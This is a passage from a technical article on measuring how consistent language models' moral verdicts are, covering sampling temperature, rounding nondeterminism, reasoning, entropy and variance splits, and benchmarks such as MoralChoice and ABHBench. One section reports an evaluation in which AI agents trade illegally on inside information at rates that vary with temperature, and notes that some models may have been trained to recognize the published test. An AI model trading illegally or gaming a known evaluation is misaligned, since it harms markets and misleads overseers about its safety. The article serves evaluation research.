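Using one seed can also mislead a researcher testing the effect of wording. Model A, the other invented model, had rates for X between 0.57 and 0.63 on five wordings. Suppose its verdict depends on a single draw, u, and it selects X whenever u is below the rate. If the seed gives u = 0.55, the model selects X on every wording and looks consistent. If the seed gives u = 0.61, it selects X on wordings 2 and 5 and Y on the other three, and looks sensitive to wording. The rates are the same in both tests, and estimating them would take many seeds.

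Commercial services may not repeat an answer exactly even with a fixed seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service diverged only rarely, at a small number of token positions.

### Temperature zero

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at a temperature of zero. Software that accepts this setting usually selects the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw but hides how close the choice was. At T = 1, a model with a gap of 0.02 would select X in 50.5% of runs, and a model with a gap of 10 would select it in more than 99.99%. At temperature zero, both select X every time, with an entropy of zero.

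Verdicts can still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large public model, produced 80 different texts when it answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

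The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The scores for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

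Such small errors can change which token ranks first only if the top two scores are almost equal. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's scores at 32,640 token positions when it processed texts singly and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions, all of which had a gap below 0.05 between the top two scores. Repeating the single-text runs changed nothing. If a verdict is one token long, a gap of 0.05 means the model would choose the higher-scoring of two verdicts about 51% of the time at T = 1, so a verdict that changes for this reason was very nearly a tie. They also tested a less precise number format, which they describe as the one used in deployment. With that format, the median gap where the top token changed was 0.125, equivalent to a rate of 53%.

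These errors are more likely to occur in long answers. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, which was the overall rate in that experiment, more than half of 400-token answers would contain at least one changed token. On a set of math problems, batching altered 53.8% of a small model's answers before it was trained to widen its score gaps and 38.1% afterward. A changed token may not affect the verdict, but it can also change the course of the remaining reasoning.

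A single test can miss the effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found it at some batch sizes with texts of 384 tokens, but at none of the batch sizes they tried with texts of 512 tokens. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of processors can also change reasoning models' answers under greedy decoding.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these errors also shift token probabilities when the temperature is above zero. But for a one-token verdict at T = 1, changing the gap by 0.05 moves the rate by little more than one percentage point, which sampling noise would hide in a test of 100 runs.

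### When the model reasons first

A model that reasons before answering may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and sampling affects each one. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the probability of an answer partway through the reasoning as an average over all the ways the reasoning could continue. The verdict rate, which is the share of repeated runs that reach a given verdict, estimates this average at the point before the reasoning begins.

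Suppose that a model considers the terminally ill mother's request for help to end her life. In 60% of runs its reasoning concentrates on her pain, and it then chooses to help with probability 0.99. In the other 40% it concentrates on the law, and it then chooses to help with probability 0.01. The overall rate is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

The model gives different verdicts across runs, even though the final token in each run has a probability close to 1. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes that one answer reflects only one of the many lines of reasoning the model might have followed, each with its own distribution over answers.

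If V is the verdict and R is the reasoning text, a standard identity from information theory splits the verdict's entropy in two:

H(V) = H(V | R) + I(V; R).

H(V) is the entropy of the verdict across all runs. H(V | R) is the average entropy that remains once the reasoning is known, and the mutual information, I(V; R), is how much knowing the reasoning reduces the entropy. In the example, H(V) is 0.97 bits, H(V | R) is 0.08 and I(V; R) is 0.89, so almost all the variation enters during the reasoning. If the model were still at 60/40 after every line of reasoning, H(V | R) would be 0.97 bits and I(V; R) would be zero.

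A researcher can estimate these quantities by generating many reasoning texts from one prompt and recording the probability of each verdict at the end of each text. The average entropy of these verdict distributions estimates H(V | R), and the entropy of their average estimates H(V). With a single reasoning text the two estimates are equal, which makes I(V; R) appear zero. When a model answers directly, reading its answer-token probabilities once can replace many runs, but this doesn't work when the model reasons first.

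I(V; R) can be high even if the arguments in the text did not determine the verdict. If a model began each text by stating a randomly chosen verdict and then defended it, the text would predict the verdict perfectly. Certainty at the end of the reasoning is not a sign of a good answer either. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that as a Qwen 2.5 model worked through math problems, its uncertainty about the next token fell similarly in correct and incorrect solutions.

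A model can still give consistent verdicts when its reasoning is sampled. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) had 15 models reason about statements on utilitarian dilemmas at a temperature of 0.5, and found a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements. The models might have been less consistent at a higher temperature.

### Instant and thinking modes compared

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* gave 100 moral scenarios to five model families, with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. Each model answered each scenario three times in each setting, and the study compared the majority verdicts.

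| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Majority verdicts that differed between modes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4% to 15% for Qwen3.5. The amount of reasoning also differed by a factor of 80 between families, so the table cannot show which family's verdicts are most sensitive to reasoning.

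Some of the differences between modes may be noise. Within one mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios, although three of the five families ran at temperature zero. If a model had a 60% chance of giving a particular verdict on a scenario in both modes, the majority verdicts from three runs in each mode would still differ 46% of the time. A second set of runs in the same mode would have shown how many changes to expect without any effect of reasoning.

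The models also named the ethical framework behind each answer, such as utilitarianism, and these labels were less stable than the verdicts. The label varied across the three runs on 4 to 22 scenarios, and the majority label differed between modes on 9% to 19% of scenarios. If the labels reflect the reasoning at all, different lines of reasoning often led to the same verdict.

In instant mode, the five families gave differing verdicts on 21 scenarios. With reasoning on, the average number of family pairs that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven, but the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the study's many comparisons. It also concerns agreement between models, so it does not show whether reasoning makes one model's verdicts more repeatable.

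Another problem is that the study chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, and disagreements that arise by chance tend to shrink in a second test, with or without reasoning. Chance could also help explain why four of the 79 scenarios with unanimous verdicts in instant mode had split verdicts in thinking mode.

### A temperature sweep with an agent

Libert and colleagues tested the effect of temperature with a published scenario in which an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information. They ran seven models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs per model at each temperature and no top-p cutoff.

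DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6, and its rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at zero to about 30% at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the law in 59% to 76% of runs at every temperature, and its rate fell slightly as temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B had rates indistinguishable from zero at every temperature. A company that tested DeepSeek only at temperature zero could badly underestimate how often it would break the law at 0.6.

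The formula for a one-token choice does not fit these results. At temperature zero it predicts a rate of 0% or 100%, but 16 of DeepSeek's 300 runs (5.3%) went against the rest, as did at least 24% of Mistral's. An agent writes a whole turn of text, so a small rounding error early on could lead to a different action. Differences between providers may also have contributed, if more than one handled the requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same public model can perform differently from one provider to another.

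Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300-run measurement six times at a fixed temperature, and the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Random sampling explains much of this for a rate near 50%, since a rate measured over 300 runs then has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. But the variation was no smaller at low temperatures, and sampling should have contributed no variation at temperature zero.

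The three models that stayed near zero may have had very large score gaps in favor of obeying the law. Libert and colleagues suggest that developers may instead have trained them to recognize this published scenario and refuse it. Either way, their consistency is weak evidence of how consistent they would be in cases where their scores are closer. At T = 1, a model making a one-token choice would select the less likely option about once in 22,000 runs with a gap of 10, but in almost half of runs with a gap of 0.1.

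## Measuring encoded moral beliefs by survey and splitting their entropy

A verdict rate depends on the question form as well as on the temperature. In the MoralChoice survey, Scherrer and colleagues used six question forms to measure both how divided the verdicts are within a single form and how much they differ between forms. They ran the survey in May and June 2023. Developers have since replaced the commercial models it covered, so its findings about particular models are dated, but the method works on any model that answers questions.

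### From answers to probabilities

The survey's basic quantity is called the action likelihood. If c(a) is the set of all texts that choose action a, the action likelihood of a in case x is the model's total probability of producing any of them:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every text s in c(a).

Nobody can list every such text, and token probabilities were unavailable for some commercial models, including GPT-4, in 2023. The researchers therefore sampled answers and sorted them by checking for an exact match, then for common variants, then for words with the same stem. The resulting verdict rate estimates the action likelihood.

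Averaging over question forms gives the marginal action likelihood,

p̄(a) = Σ w(z) p(a | z(x)),

where z(x) is the case as form z presents it, and the weights w(z) add up to 1. This is the probability that the model chooses a when someone picks the form at random. Ideally, the weights would match how often real users ask in each way. Scherrer and colleagues consider that distribution hard to establish and leave the choice to the analyst. They gave their six forms equal weight.

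### Within-form entropy and between-form divergence

Suppose a model has verdict distributions p₁ to p_K under K forms, with average p̄. The entropy of p̄, called the marginal entropy, measures how unpredictable the verdict is to someone who does not know which form the model received.

The within-form entropy is the average of the entropies of the separate forms. The survey calls it the average question-form-specific action entropy, or QF-E:

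QF-E = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ).

The between-form divergence measures how far the forms lie from their average. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and the average of these values is known as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The survey reports it as question-form consistency, or QF-C, by subtracting it from 1:

1 − QF-C = (1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄).

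Scherrer and colleagues define the two metrics separately, but together they account for all of the marginal entropy. Written out, the divergence of one form is

KL(pₖ ‖ p̄) = Σₐ pₖ(a) log₂ pₖ(a) − Σₐ pₖ(a) log₂ p̄(a).

The first sum equals −H(pₖ), so averaging it over the forms gives −QF-E. In the second sum, averaging replaces pₖ(a) with p̄(a), and −Σₐ p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a) is the marginal entropy. Therefore

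H(p̄) = QF-E + (1 − QF-C),

or marginal entropy = within-form entropy + between-form divergence. The identity also holds for unequal weights, provided the analyst uses the same weights in every average. It has the same structure as the earlier split of a verdict's entropy by reasoning text, with the question form in place of the reasoning.

Model B, one of the two invented models that select X in 60% of 500 runs, shows how the parts add up.

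| Wording | Model B, rate of X | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Model B's marginal entropy is 0.97 bits. Knowing the wording removes 0.51 bits, about half of the uncertainty about its verdict, and leaves 0.46. Model A, with rates between 0.57 and 0.63, also has a marginal entropy of 0.97 bits, but knowing the wording removes almost none of it (0.00 bits after rounding).

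### Reading the two numbers together

A model with low within-form entropy and low divergence gives nearly the same verdict on every form of the question. If entropy is low but divergence is high, the model's verdicts are consistent within each form but differ between forms. Scherrer and colleagues find this pattern hard to interpret, since the model seems to hold a definite belief that changes with the format. High within-form entropy with low divergence describes a model like A, whose verdicts are split on every form.

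The survey counts a model as uncertain if its QF-E is above 0.7 and as inconsistent if its divergence is above 0.4. These two quantities add up to the marginal entropy, so a model above both thresholds would have a marginal entropy above 1.1 bits. The maximum for a two-option verdict is 1 bit, so no model can appear in the uncertain and inconsistent region of the survey's charts.

The same limit can hide a form effect. Suppose a model selects X in 80% of runs on three forms and 20% on the other three. Its marginal entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is within-form entropy and 0.28 is divergence. The survey's thresholds would classify this model as uncertain and consistent, although its majority verdict on three forms is the opposite of its verdict on the other three. Readers can see this reversal only if the six rates are reported separately.

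A high QF-E alone does not show that a model's uncertainty is justified. A weighted coin can also have a high QF-E, as can a model that answers at random because it does not understand the instructions. Comparing QF-E on hard and clear cases can rule out a weighted coin, but not a model that copies the spread of human opinion.

### Building and administering the survey

The scenarios draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, which has ten rules. Five forbid harms such as killing and depriving anyone of freedom. The other five concern trust and include not cheating and doing one's duty.

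For the clear cases, Scherrer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write situations in which one action followed a given rule and the other broke it and was obviously worse. GPT-4 produced 1,142, and the researchers kept 687 after removing duplicates and cases that the annotators found ambiguous. They report that all three annotators agreed in 90% of cases on whether one action was clearly preferable. About nine in ten of the annotators lived in the United States, so these judgments of clarity come from a mostly American panel.

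For the hard cases, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas by hand and had text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, produce 2,000 more in the same style. Its instructions told it to add a detail that made breaking the rule more attractive. Manual review reduced the collection to 680. (The paper's stated total of 1,767 scenarios does not match the two sets, which add up to 1,367.)

The hard and clear sets differ in more than difficulty. Different models wrote most of the scenarios in each set, and the average description is 36 words long in the hard set but 15 in the clear one. A model that had trouble following longer texts would look more uncertain on the hard cases for that reason alone. Two of the tested models also wrote many of the scenarios.

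Twelve of the 28 models had public parameters, and 16 were available only through commercial services. The smallest was Google's flan-t5-small, with 80 million parameters. The researchers asked every question in a fresh conversation at a temperature of 1, with no cutoff for unlikely tokens. They collected five answers per form for clear cases and ten for hard ones, for a total of 30 answers per clear case, 60 per hard case, and about 61,000 per model.

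The three templates asked respectively for a letter, a repetition of the preferred action, and a yes or no. Each had a header with instructions to give only a permitted answer and not to begin by saying "I am an AI language model" or "I cannot answer".

### Results on the clear cases

Most models gave a high probability to the action that the annotators preferred. Only GPT-4 and Anthropic's claude-instant-v1.1 chose it consistently, and GPT-4 had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios.

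Low entropy did not guarantee a good verdict. At least seven of the 28 models gave a probability of 75% or more to the worse action on two of the clear cases, one about dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck and the other about taking a shortcut in a marathon. Models that were both certain and consistent still rarely made strong errors. None made more than six in the 74 scenarios about cheating, or more than seven in the 244 about deception.

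Six small models were much less certain than the rest, and splitting their entropy points to two different explanations. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 had low within-form entropy and high divergence, like model B. Scherrer and colleagues read the answers and found that the verdicts changed with the order of the actions and the template. They suspect the models had seen more training examples resembling the letter and repetition templates than the yes-or-no one.

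Unlike OpenAI's three models, Google's flan-t5-small and two small BigScience models, bloomz-560m and bloomz-1b1, gave divided answers within each question form, and their answers agreed fairly well across forms. Judged by marginal entropy alone, they would have seemed to have the same problem as OpenAI's models, but changing the question form would do little to make their answers less divided.

These three models are also the survey's best evidence against treating high within-form entropy as a sign of moral reflection, because the most likely explanation for their divided answers is that they could not do the task.

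### Results on the hard cases

Most models were uncertain on the hard cases. The exceptions were text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, claude-instant-v1.1, claude-v1.3, Google's text-bison-001 and flan-t5-xl, the largest flan-t5 model in the survey. These seven models had an average marginal entropy of 0.7 bits, which Scherrer and colleagues translate into a split of roughly 80/20. That translation assumes the split is similar in every case. A model that was evenly divided on 70% of cases and fully consistent on the other 30% would also average 0.7 bits.

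To test whether the models with clear preferences agreed with each other, the researchers took the models that were both certain and consistent on the hard cases and correlated each pair's marginal action likelihoods across scenarios. GPT-4, the two Claude models and text-bison-001 formed one cluster, with every pairwise correlation at 0.75 or above. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster, which contained all the open models in the comparison and two commercial models from AI21 Labs.

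All four models would continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people would die, and all four would take medicine for refugees from a pharmacy against the authorities' orders. They would also use deadly force to stop a prison revolt. A blanket preference for the rule-abiding option cannot explain these choices. However, GPT-4 would write software that eliminates jobs and force a sick sister to take her medicine, while the other three would refuse to do either.

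Separate models answering at random could not produce correlations this high, and a simple preference for the first option would cancel out of the averages because each case appeared in both orders. The shared preferences were therefore a real feature of these models. Their origin is less certain. Scherrer and colleagues suggest they came from training on human preferences, but Google had not disclosed whether text-bison-001 received such training. Size may also explain them, since the models with low marginal entropy tended to be the largest in their families. Flan-t5-xl had low entropy even though it had only been fine-tuned on academic tasks, so a model can develop clear preferences on hard cases without preference training.

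The models came from only three developers, and agreement among even four developers' models would not make the verdicts right. Companies that use similar training data and guidelines for human raters could pass on the same mistake to their models.

### The influence of the chosen forms

The identity divides the variation produced by the analyst's chosen question forms, so other forms can give a different division. Suppose a model always selects X when the template asks for a letter or a repetition, but always answers "yes" when asked whether it prefers one action over the other. With the yes-or-no template, it selects X in one order and Y in the other. Across the three templates and two orders, it therefore selects X on five of the six forms. Its marginal entropy is 0.65 bits, all of it divergence between forms. The entropy would be zero without the yes-or-no template and 1 bit with only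 that template.

In both of the survey's sets, a large majority of models were more uncertain with the yes-or-no template than with the others. Several models, including text-davinci-001 and Cohere's command-medium, were sensitive to the order of the actions in all three templates.

The six forms also keep the same wording for the scenario itself, including the terminally ill mother's request, and change only the instructions, the order and the required answer. QF-C therefore measures consistency only across these six forms. A model could score perfectly on it and still reverse its verdict when the scenario is paraphrased, as models did in the experiment by Libert and colleagues.

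Decoding settings also affect how the entropy is divided. Scherrer and colleagues repeated the survey with greedy decoding on six models that had shown high marginal entropy. The overall pattern of preferences remained, but QF-E fell to zero because each model always gave the same verdict to a given question form. By the paper's definitions, the marginal entropy then equals 1 − QF-C, although its appendix states that it equals QF-C.

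With one-token answers, model A would have zero entropy under greedy decoding, because it gives X the higher probability on every wording. Model B would select X on three wordings and Y on two, so its marginal entropy would still be 0.97 bits, all of it divergence between wordings. A survey at temperature zero can therefore detect form effects, but it cannot detect that A splits its probability between X and Y.

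### Refusals and small samples

When a model gave no valid answer on a form, the survey set its likelihood for each action to 0.5, so a refusal counted as complete uncertainty. Suppose a model selects X every time on five forms and refuses every time on the sixth. All its verdicts agree, but the rule adds 0.17 bits of within-form entropy and 0.25 bits of divergence. If it refused on all six forms, it would score as completely uncertain but fully consistent across forms.

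Most models returned unusable answers in about 1% of cases. Refusals were more common on hard cases, especially from gpt-3.5-turbo, text-bison-001 and three of the smaller models. The larger models usually referred to the scenario when they refused, so the rule may have counted some deliberate refusals as indecision. Reporting refusals as a third outcome would be clearer, but it would raise the maximum entropy from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the thresholds would have to change.

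A less visible problem is that small samples make measured entropy too low on average. A model evenly divided between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, but the closest possible split of five answers is 3 to 2, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and more lopsided splits have less. The bias is larger for the separate forms, with five answers each, than for the pooled set of 30, and this difference creates apparent divergence between the forms that does not exist.

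The table gives the average result of measuring six forms that have identical underlying probabilities, and so no true divergence. The figures follow from the binomial distribution.

| True split on every form | True QF-E (bits) | Answers per form | Average measured QF-E | Average measured divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 75/25 | 0.81 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
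| 75/25 | 0.81 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

The false divergence is too small to push a model past the survey's inconsistency threshold of 0.4 by itself, so the finding about OpenAI's three small models still holds. The effect on QF-E is a bigger problem, because the survey used five answers per form for clear cases and ten for hard ones. A model with a 75/25 split everywhere would, on average, score 0.64 on the clear set and 0.73 on the hard set. With the 0.7 threshold, it would count as certain about clear cases and uncertain about hard ones, even though its split was the same for both.

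That bias of about 0.09 bits could not turn near-unanimous verdicts into even splits, a difference many of the models showed, but it could mislead someone comparing models near the threshold. The obvious remedy is to collect more answers, with the same number in both sets. For K equally weighted forms with M answers each, the false divergence is roughly (K − 1)/(2KM ln 2) bits, unless the verdicts are almost unanimous. With six forms and 100 answers per form, it is about 0.006 bits. Model A's measured divergence of 0.002 bits, over five wordings with 100 runs each, is less than would be expected from chance alone. Researchers who can't do that many runs could simulate identical forms and compare the result with their measurement, or use variance-based measures, which can be corrected exactly.

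### Moral choices in a video game

Later researchers have reused the MoralChoice scenarios, for example to test a model before and after training. Others have built surveys that address some of MoralChoice's limitations. *ABHBench* takes its cases from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids living among humans. The model plays an android. It receives screenshots and dialogue, keeps notes on the story, and chooses what the android does next. The benchmark scores 30 decisions in which human and android interests conflict, such as whether to disobey an owner who is threatening a child.

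For each decision, the benchmark presents the options in every possible order equally often, without changing the story or notes. A choice between two options gets 118 answers, 59 in each order. The researchers chose this number to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized order effect.

Two of the benchmark's scores correspond closely to parts of the entropy identity. *Certainty* is calculated by pooling the answers over all orders, dividing their entropy by the maximum for that number of options, and subtracting the result from 1. It therefore tracks marginal entropy, which combines split answers within an order with disagreement between orders. *Stability* is 1 minus the average of Cramér's V, a measure of association that here runs from 0, when order and choice are unrelated, to 1, when order determines choice.

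| Model | Stability | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.988 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | 0.963 | 0.885 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.945 | 0.665 |
| o3 | 0.935 | 0.787 |
| o3-mini | 0.925 | 0.636 |
| Random choice | 0.902 | 0.005 |

Random choice scored above 0.9 for Stability in *ABHBench*, as did all 12 models, so these scores are weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that moral choices are generally robust to order. Cramér's V has the same small-sample problem as divergence, because two sets of 59 coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads. Even without any order effect, it averages about 0.07 for a two-option choice. A model that always makes the same choice gets a perfect score, so Stability partly measures the same thing as Certainty. The useful range of the score starts at about 0.90, and o3-mini is near the bottom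 of that range.

In one scene, the android Kara can take a gun from her violent owner's room. O3-mini took it in 64.4% of answers when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second, so the order reversed its majority verdict. Cramér's V between option order and verdict is 0.25. In the MoralChoice survey's terms, the marginal entropy of 1.00 bit consists of an average entropy of 0.95 bits within each order and a divergence of 0.05 bits between orders. A small divergence in bits can therefore accompany a change that users would notice.

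The benchmark also reports far higher Stability for moral choices than for the game's other choices, where scores range from 0.333 to 0.778. This difference is probably an artifact, because every model's Stability on the other choices equals the share of those choices on which all answers agreed. That can happen only if order completely determined the verdict wherever answers differed, yet none of these order effects was statistically significant. Collecting only one answer per order would produce this pattern.

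*ABHBench* treats Certainty as a merit and recommends keeping near-random models such as o3-mini away from moral decisions. But its results show that certainty alone doesn't make a model's verdicts good. GPT-4o mini was the most certain of the 12 models, yet it acted to protect the threatened child in only 9.7% of answers and had the lowest score for preventing harm.

Comparing Certainty between models also requires caution. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, but the researchers could not set one for the reasoning models. For a one-token answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 turns a 60/40 split into 79/21, which would raise Certainty from 0.03 to 0.27. Models are also given partly different decisions, because their earlier choices lead to different branches of the story.

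The benchmark gives a further reason not to generalize from one way of presenting a case. In a text-only dilemma, an android can obtain vital information by shooting another android. GPT-4.1 mini chose to shoot in all 118 answers, but never did so in the matching scene of the game. Its choices had zero entropy within each version, but pooling the versions would give 1 bit of marginal entropy, all of it divergence. Nine of the 12 models shot at significantly different rates in the two versions, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. The game adds people, dialogue and a history, so some of the change could be a reasonable response to a richer case.

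Asking models to judge an android's options from outside, instead of acting as the android, also changed some models' verdicts substantially. In the text-only dilemma, the rate at which Gemma 3 27B favored shooting rose from 38% to 92%, while o3's fell from 87% to 50%. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of 35 such comparisons remained significant.

### Whether the choices form a ranking

A model with low entropy on every case may still lack coherent preferences. It could firmly judge cheating worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than cheating. These preferences are intransitive, so no ranking can represent them. Neither QF-E nor QF-C would reveal the problem, because each judgment is steady on its own.

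*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests for this with short descriptions of violations of seven principles: authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, sanctity, care for people's physical well-being, and care for their emotional well-being. Each of five models picks the worse of two violations. The seven principles make 21 pairs, which the study repeated at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gives 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model, or 60 sets in all.

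The study read the probabilities of the answer tokens "1" and "2" directly. This removes the small-sample bias but limited the test to models that expose these probabilities, with reasoning switched off. Models that can write out their reasoning may reach different conclusions, and the study cites earlier work in which first-token probabilities did not match the answers models went on to write.

The study applied three standards. The weakest requires one ranking to agree with the more probable choice in every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. A stricter version requires a probability of at least 0.9 for every choice, and eight sets met it, six of them from GPT-5.2. The third allows for an agent who holds several rankings and draws one at random each time. This is the closest to a model whose changing verdicts each express a coherent moral view, and 13 sets were compatible with it. So the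 study offers little support for the idea that these models vary because they sample from several coherent outlooks.

The order in which the violations were presented strongly affected the results. Each model had six pairs of sets that differed only in which violation came first, and in 26 of the 30 pairs the two sets produced different rankings or different failures of transitivity. At one level of severity, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. Passing the test in a single order is therefore weak evidence of moral preferences. If the prompts followed one fixed list of principles, a model that always chose the first violation would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse that ranking.

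Averaging hid most of this. When the transitivity study averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the weakest standard and the standard for mixed rankings. Their average rankings were almost the same, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. The study describes these rankings as artifacts that match none of the separate sets. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking matches its ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

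A small example shows how an average can create a ranking. Suppose a model compares violations x, y and z under two question forms.

| Probability of judging | Form 1 | Form 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x worse than y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| y worse than z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| x worse than z | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Under form 1, the model judges x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x. Under form 2, it reverses all three judgments. Averaging the two forms ranks x as worst, then y, then z, although the model's judgments under either form are cyclic and fit no ranking.

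The marginal action likelihood in the MoralChoice survey is the same kind of average, taken over question forms. In a single two-option case, averaging cannot create a preference that no question form shows, because the average can exceed one half only if at least one form does. This guarantee does not hold when a researcher compares averages across several options or principles. Testing each form before averaging would show whether the ranking was already present in the individual forms.

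A ranking that survives this test may still reflect how serious the examples are rather than how the model ranks principles. Human raters judged the examples of physical harm more serious than the examples of disloyalty at every level of severity, so a model that responded only to the seriousness of each example would also rank physical harm above disloyalty.

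## Splitting variance between paraphrases and repeated runs

Variance is easier than entropy to correct for small samples, because a researcher can calculate how much variance a limited number of runs should produce and subtract it.

### The variance of a yes/no verdict

Suppose a verdict scores 1 if the model selects option X and 0 if it selects the alternative. With a verdict rate of p, the score has a variance of p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. If the model answers K wordings with rates p₁ to p_K and an average rate of p̄, the law of total variance divides the overall variance in two:

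p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − p̄)².

The first term is the within-wording variance, which is the variance between runs of the same prompt, averaged over wordings. The second is the between-wording variance. They correspond to the within-form entropy and between-form divergence in the MoralChoice survey.

Models A and B, the two invented models that each select X in 60% of 500 runs, both have an overall variance of 0.24. Almost all of A's variance is between repeated runs of the same wording. B's variance is 0.089 within wordings and 0.151 between them, so wording accounts for 63% of it.

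Psychologists make a similar distinction when they test people, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies their terms to language models. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores across repeats of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores across prompts with the same meaning. Two runs of model A disagree 48% of the time whether or not the wording changes. Two runs of model B disagree 18% of the time on the same wording and 56% of the time on different wordings.

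Separating the variance between paraphrases from the variance between repeated runs requires several runs of each wording. *Brittlebench* applies the law of total variance to right and wrong answers on ordinary benchmarks, and finds that prompt changes that preserve the meaning account for up to half of a model's variance. However, it uses only one run per prompt, so its prompt component also contains sampling noise, and the paper treats it as an upper bound on the variance due to prompt changes.

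### Subtracting the sampling noise

Even if wording had no effect, the measured rates would differ a little by chance. A rate measured over n runs has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. Libert and colleagues remove this noise in four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the measured rates across paraphrases, dividing by K − 1.
2. Subtract p̄(1 − p̄)/n, the variance expected if every paraphrase had the same true rate.
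3. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. Divide by the largest value that step 1 can produce, take the square root, and subtract it from 1.

The result is the stability score, S. For five paraphrases, the variance is largest, at 0.30, when two rates are 0 and three are 1, or the reverse. S is then 0, apart from a small effect of the noise correction. S is 1 when no variance remains after the subtraction. If a scenario has several levels of stakes, the variances are averaged over the levels before the square root is taken.

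| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the five measured rates | 0.0007 | 0.1888 |
| Variance expected from 100 runs each | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Between-wording variance after correction | 0 | 0.186 |
| Stability score S | 1 | 0.21 |

Model A's rates vary less than chance would produce on average, so the correction leaves nothing.

The correction is approximate. When the true rates differ, step 2 subtracts too much. For B, it subtracts 0.0024, but the sampling variance of the rates is about 0.0009. The difference hardly matters with 100 runs, but with five, step 2 would subtract 0.048 instead of 0.018. Step 3 creates a bias in the other direction, because it discards negative estimates and keeps positive ones. A perfectly stable model with rates near one half would score about 0.96 on average over five levels of stakes, so small departures from 1 mean little.

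### More wordings or more runs

The same two components show how to spend a limited number of runs. If a researcher draws K wordings at random and runs each n times, the average rate has an error variance of

between-wording variance / K + within-wording variance / (Kn).

For B, the first part is 0.186/5, which gives a standard error of 0.19. The second is 0.089/500, which gives a standard error of 0.01. Extra runs reduce only the second part.

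| Design | Total runs | Standard error, model A | Standard error, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wordings, 100 runs each | 500 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 5 wordings, 10,000 runs each | 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| 20 wordings, 25 runs each | 500 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 250 wordings, 2 runs each | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

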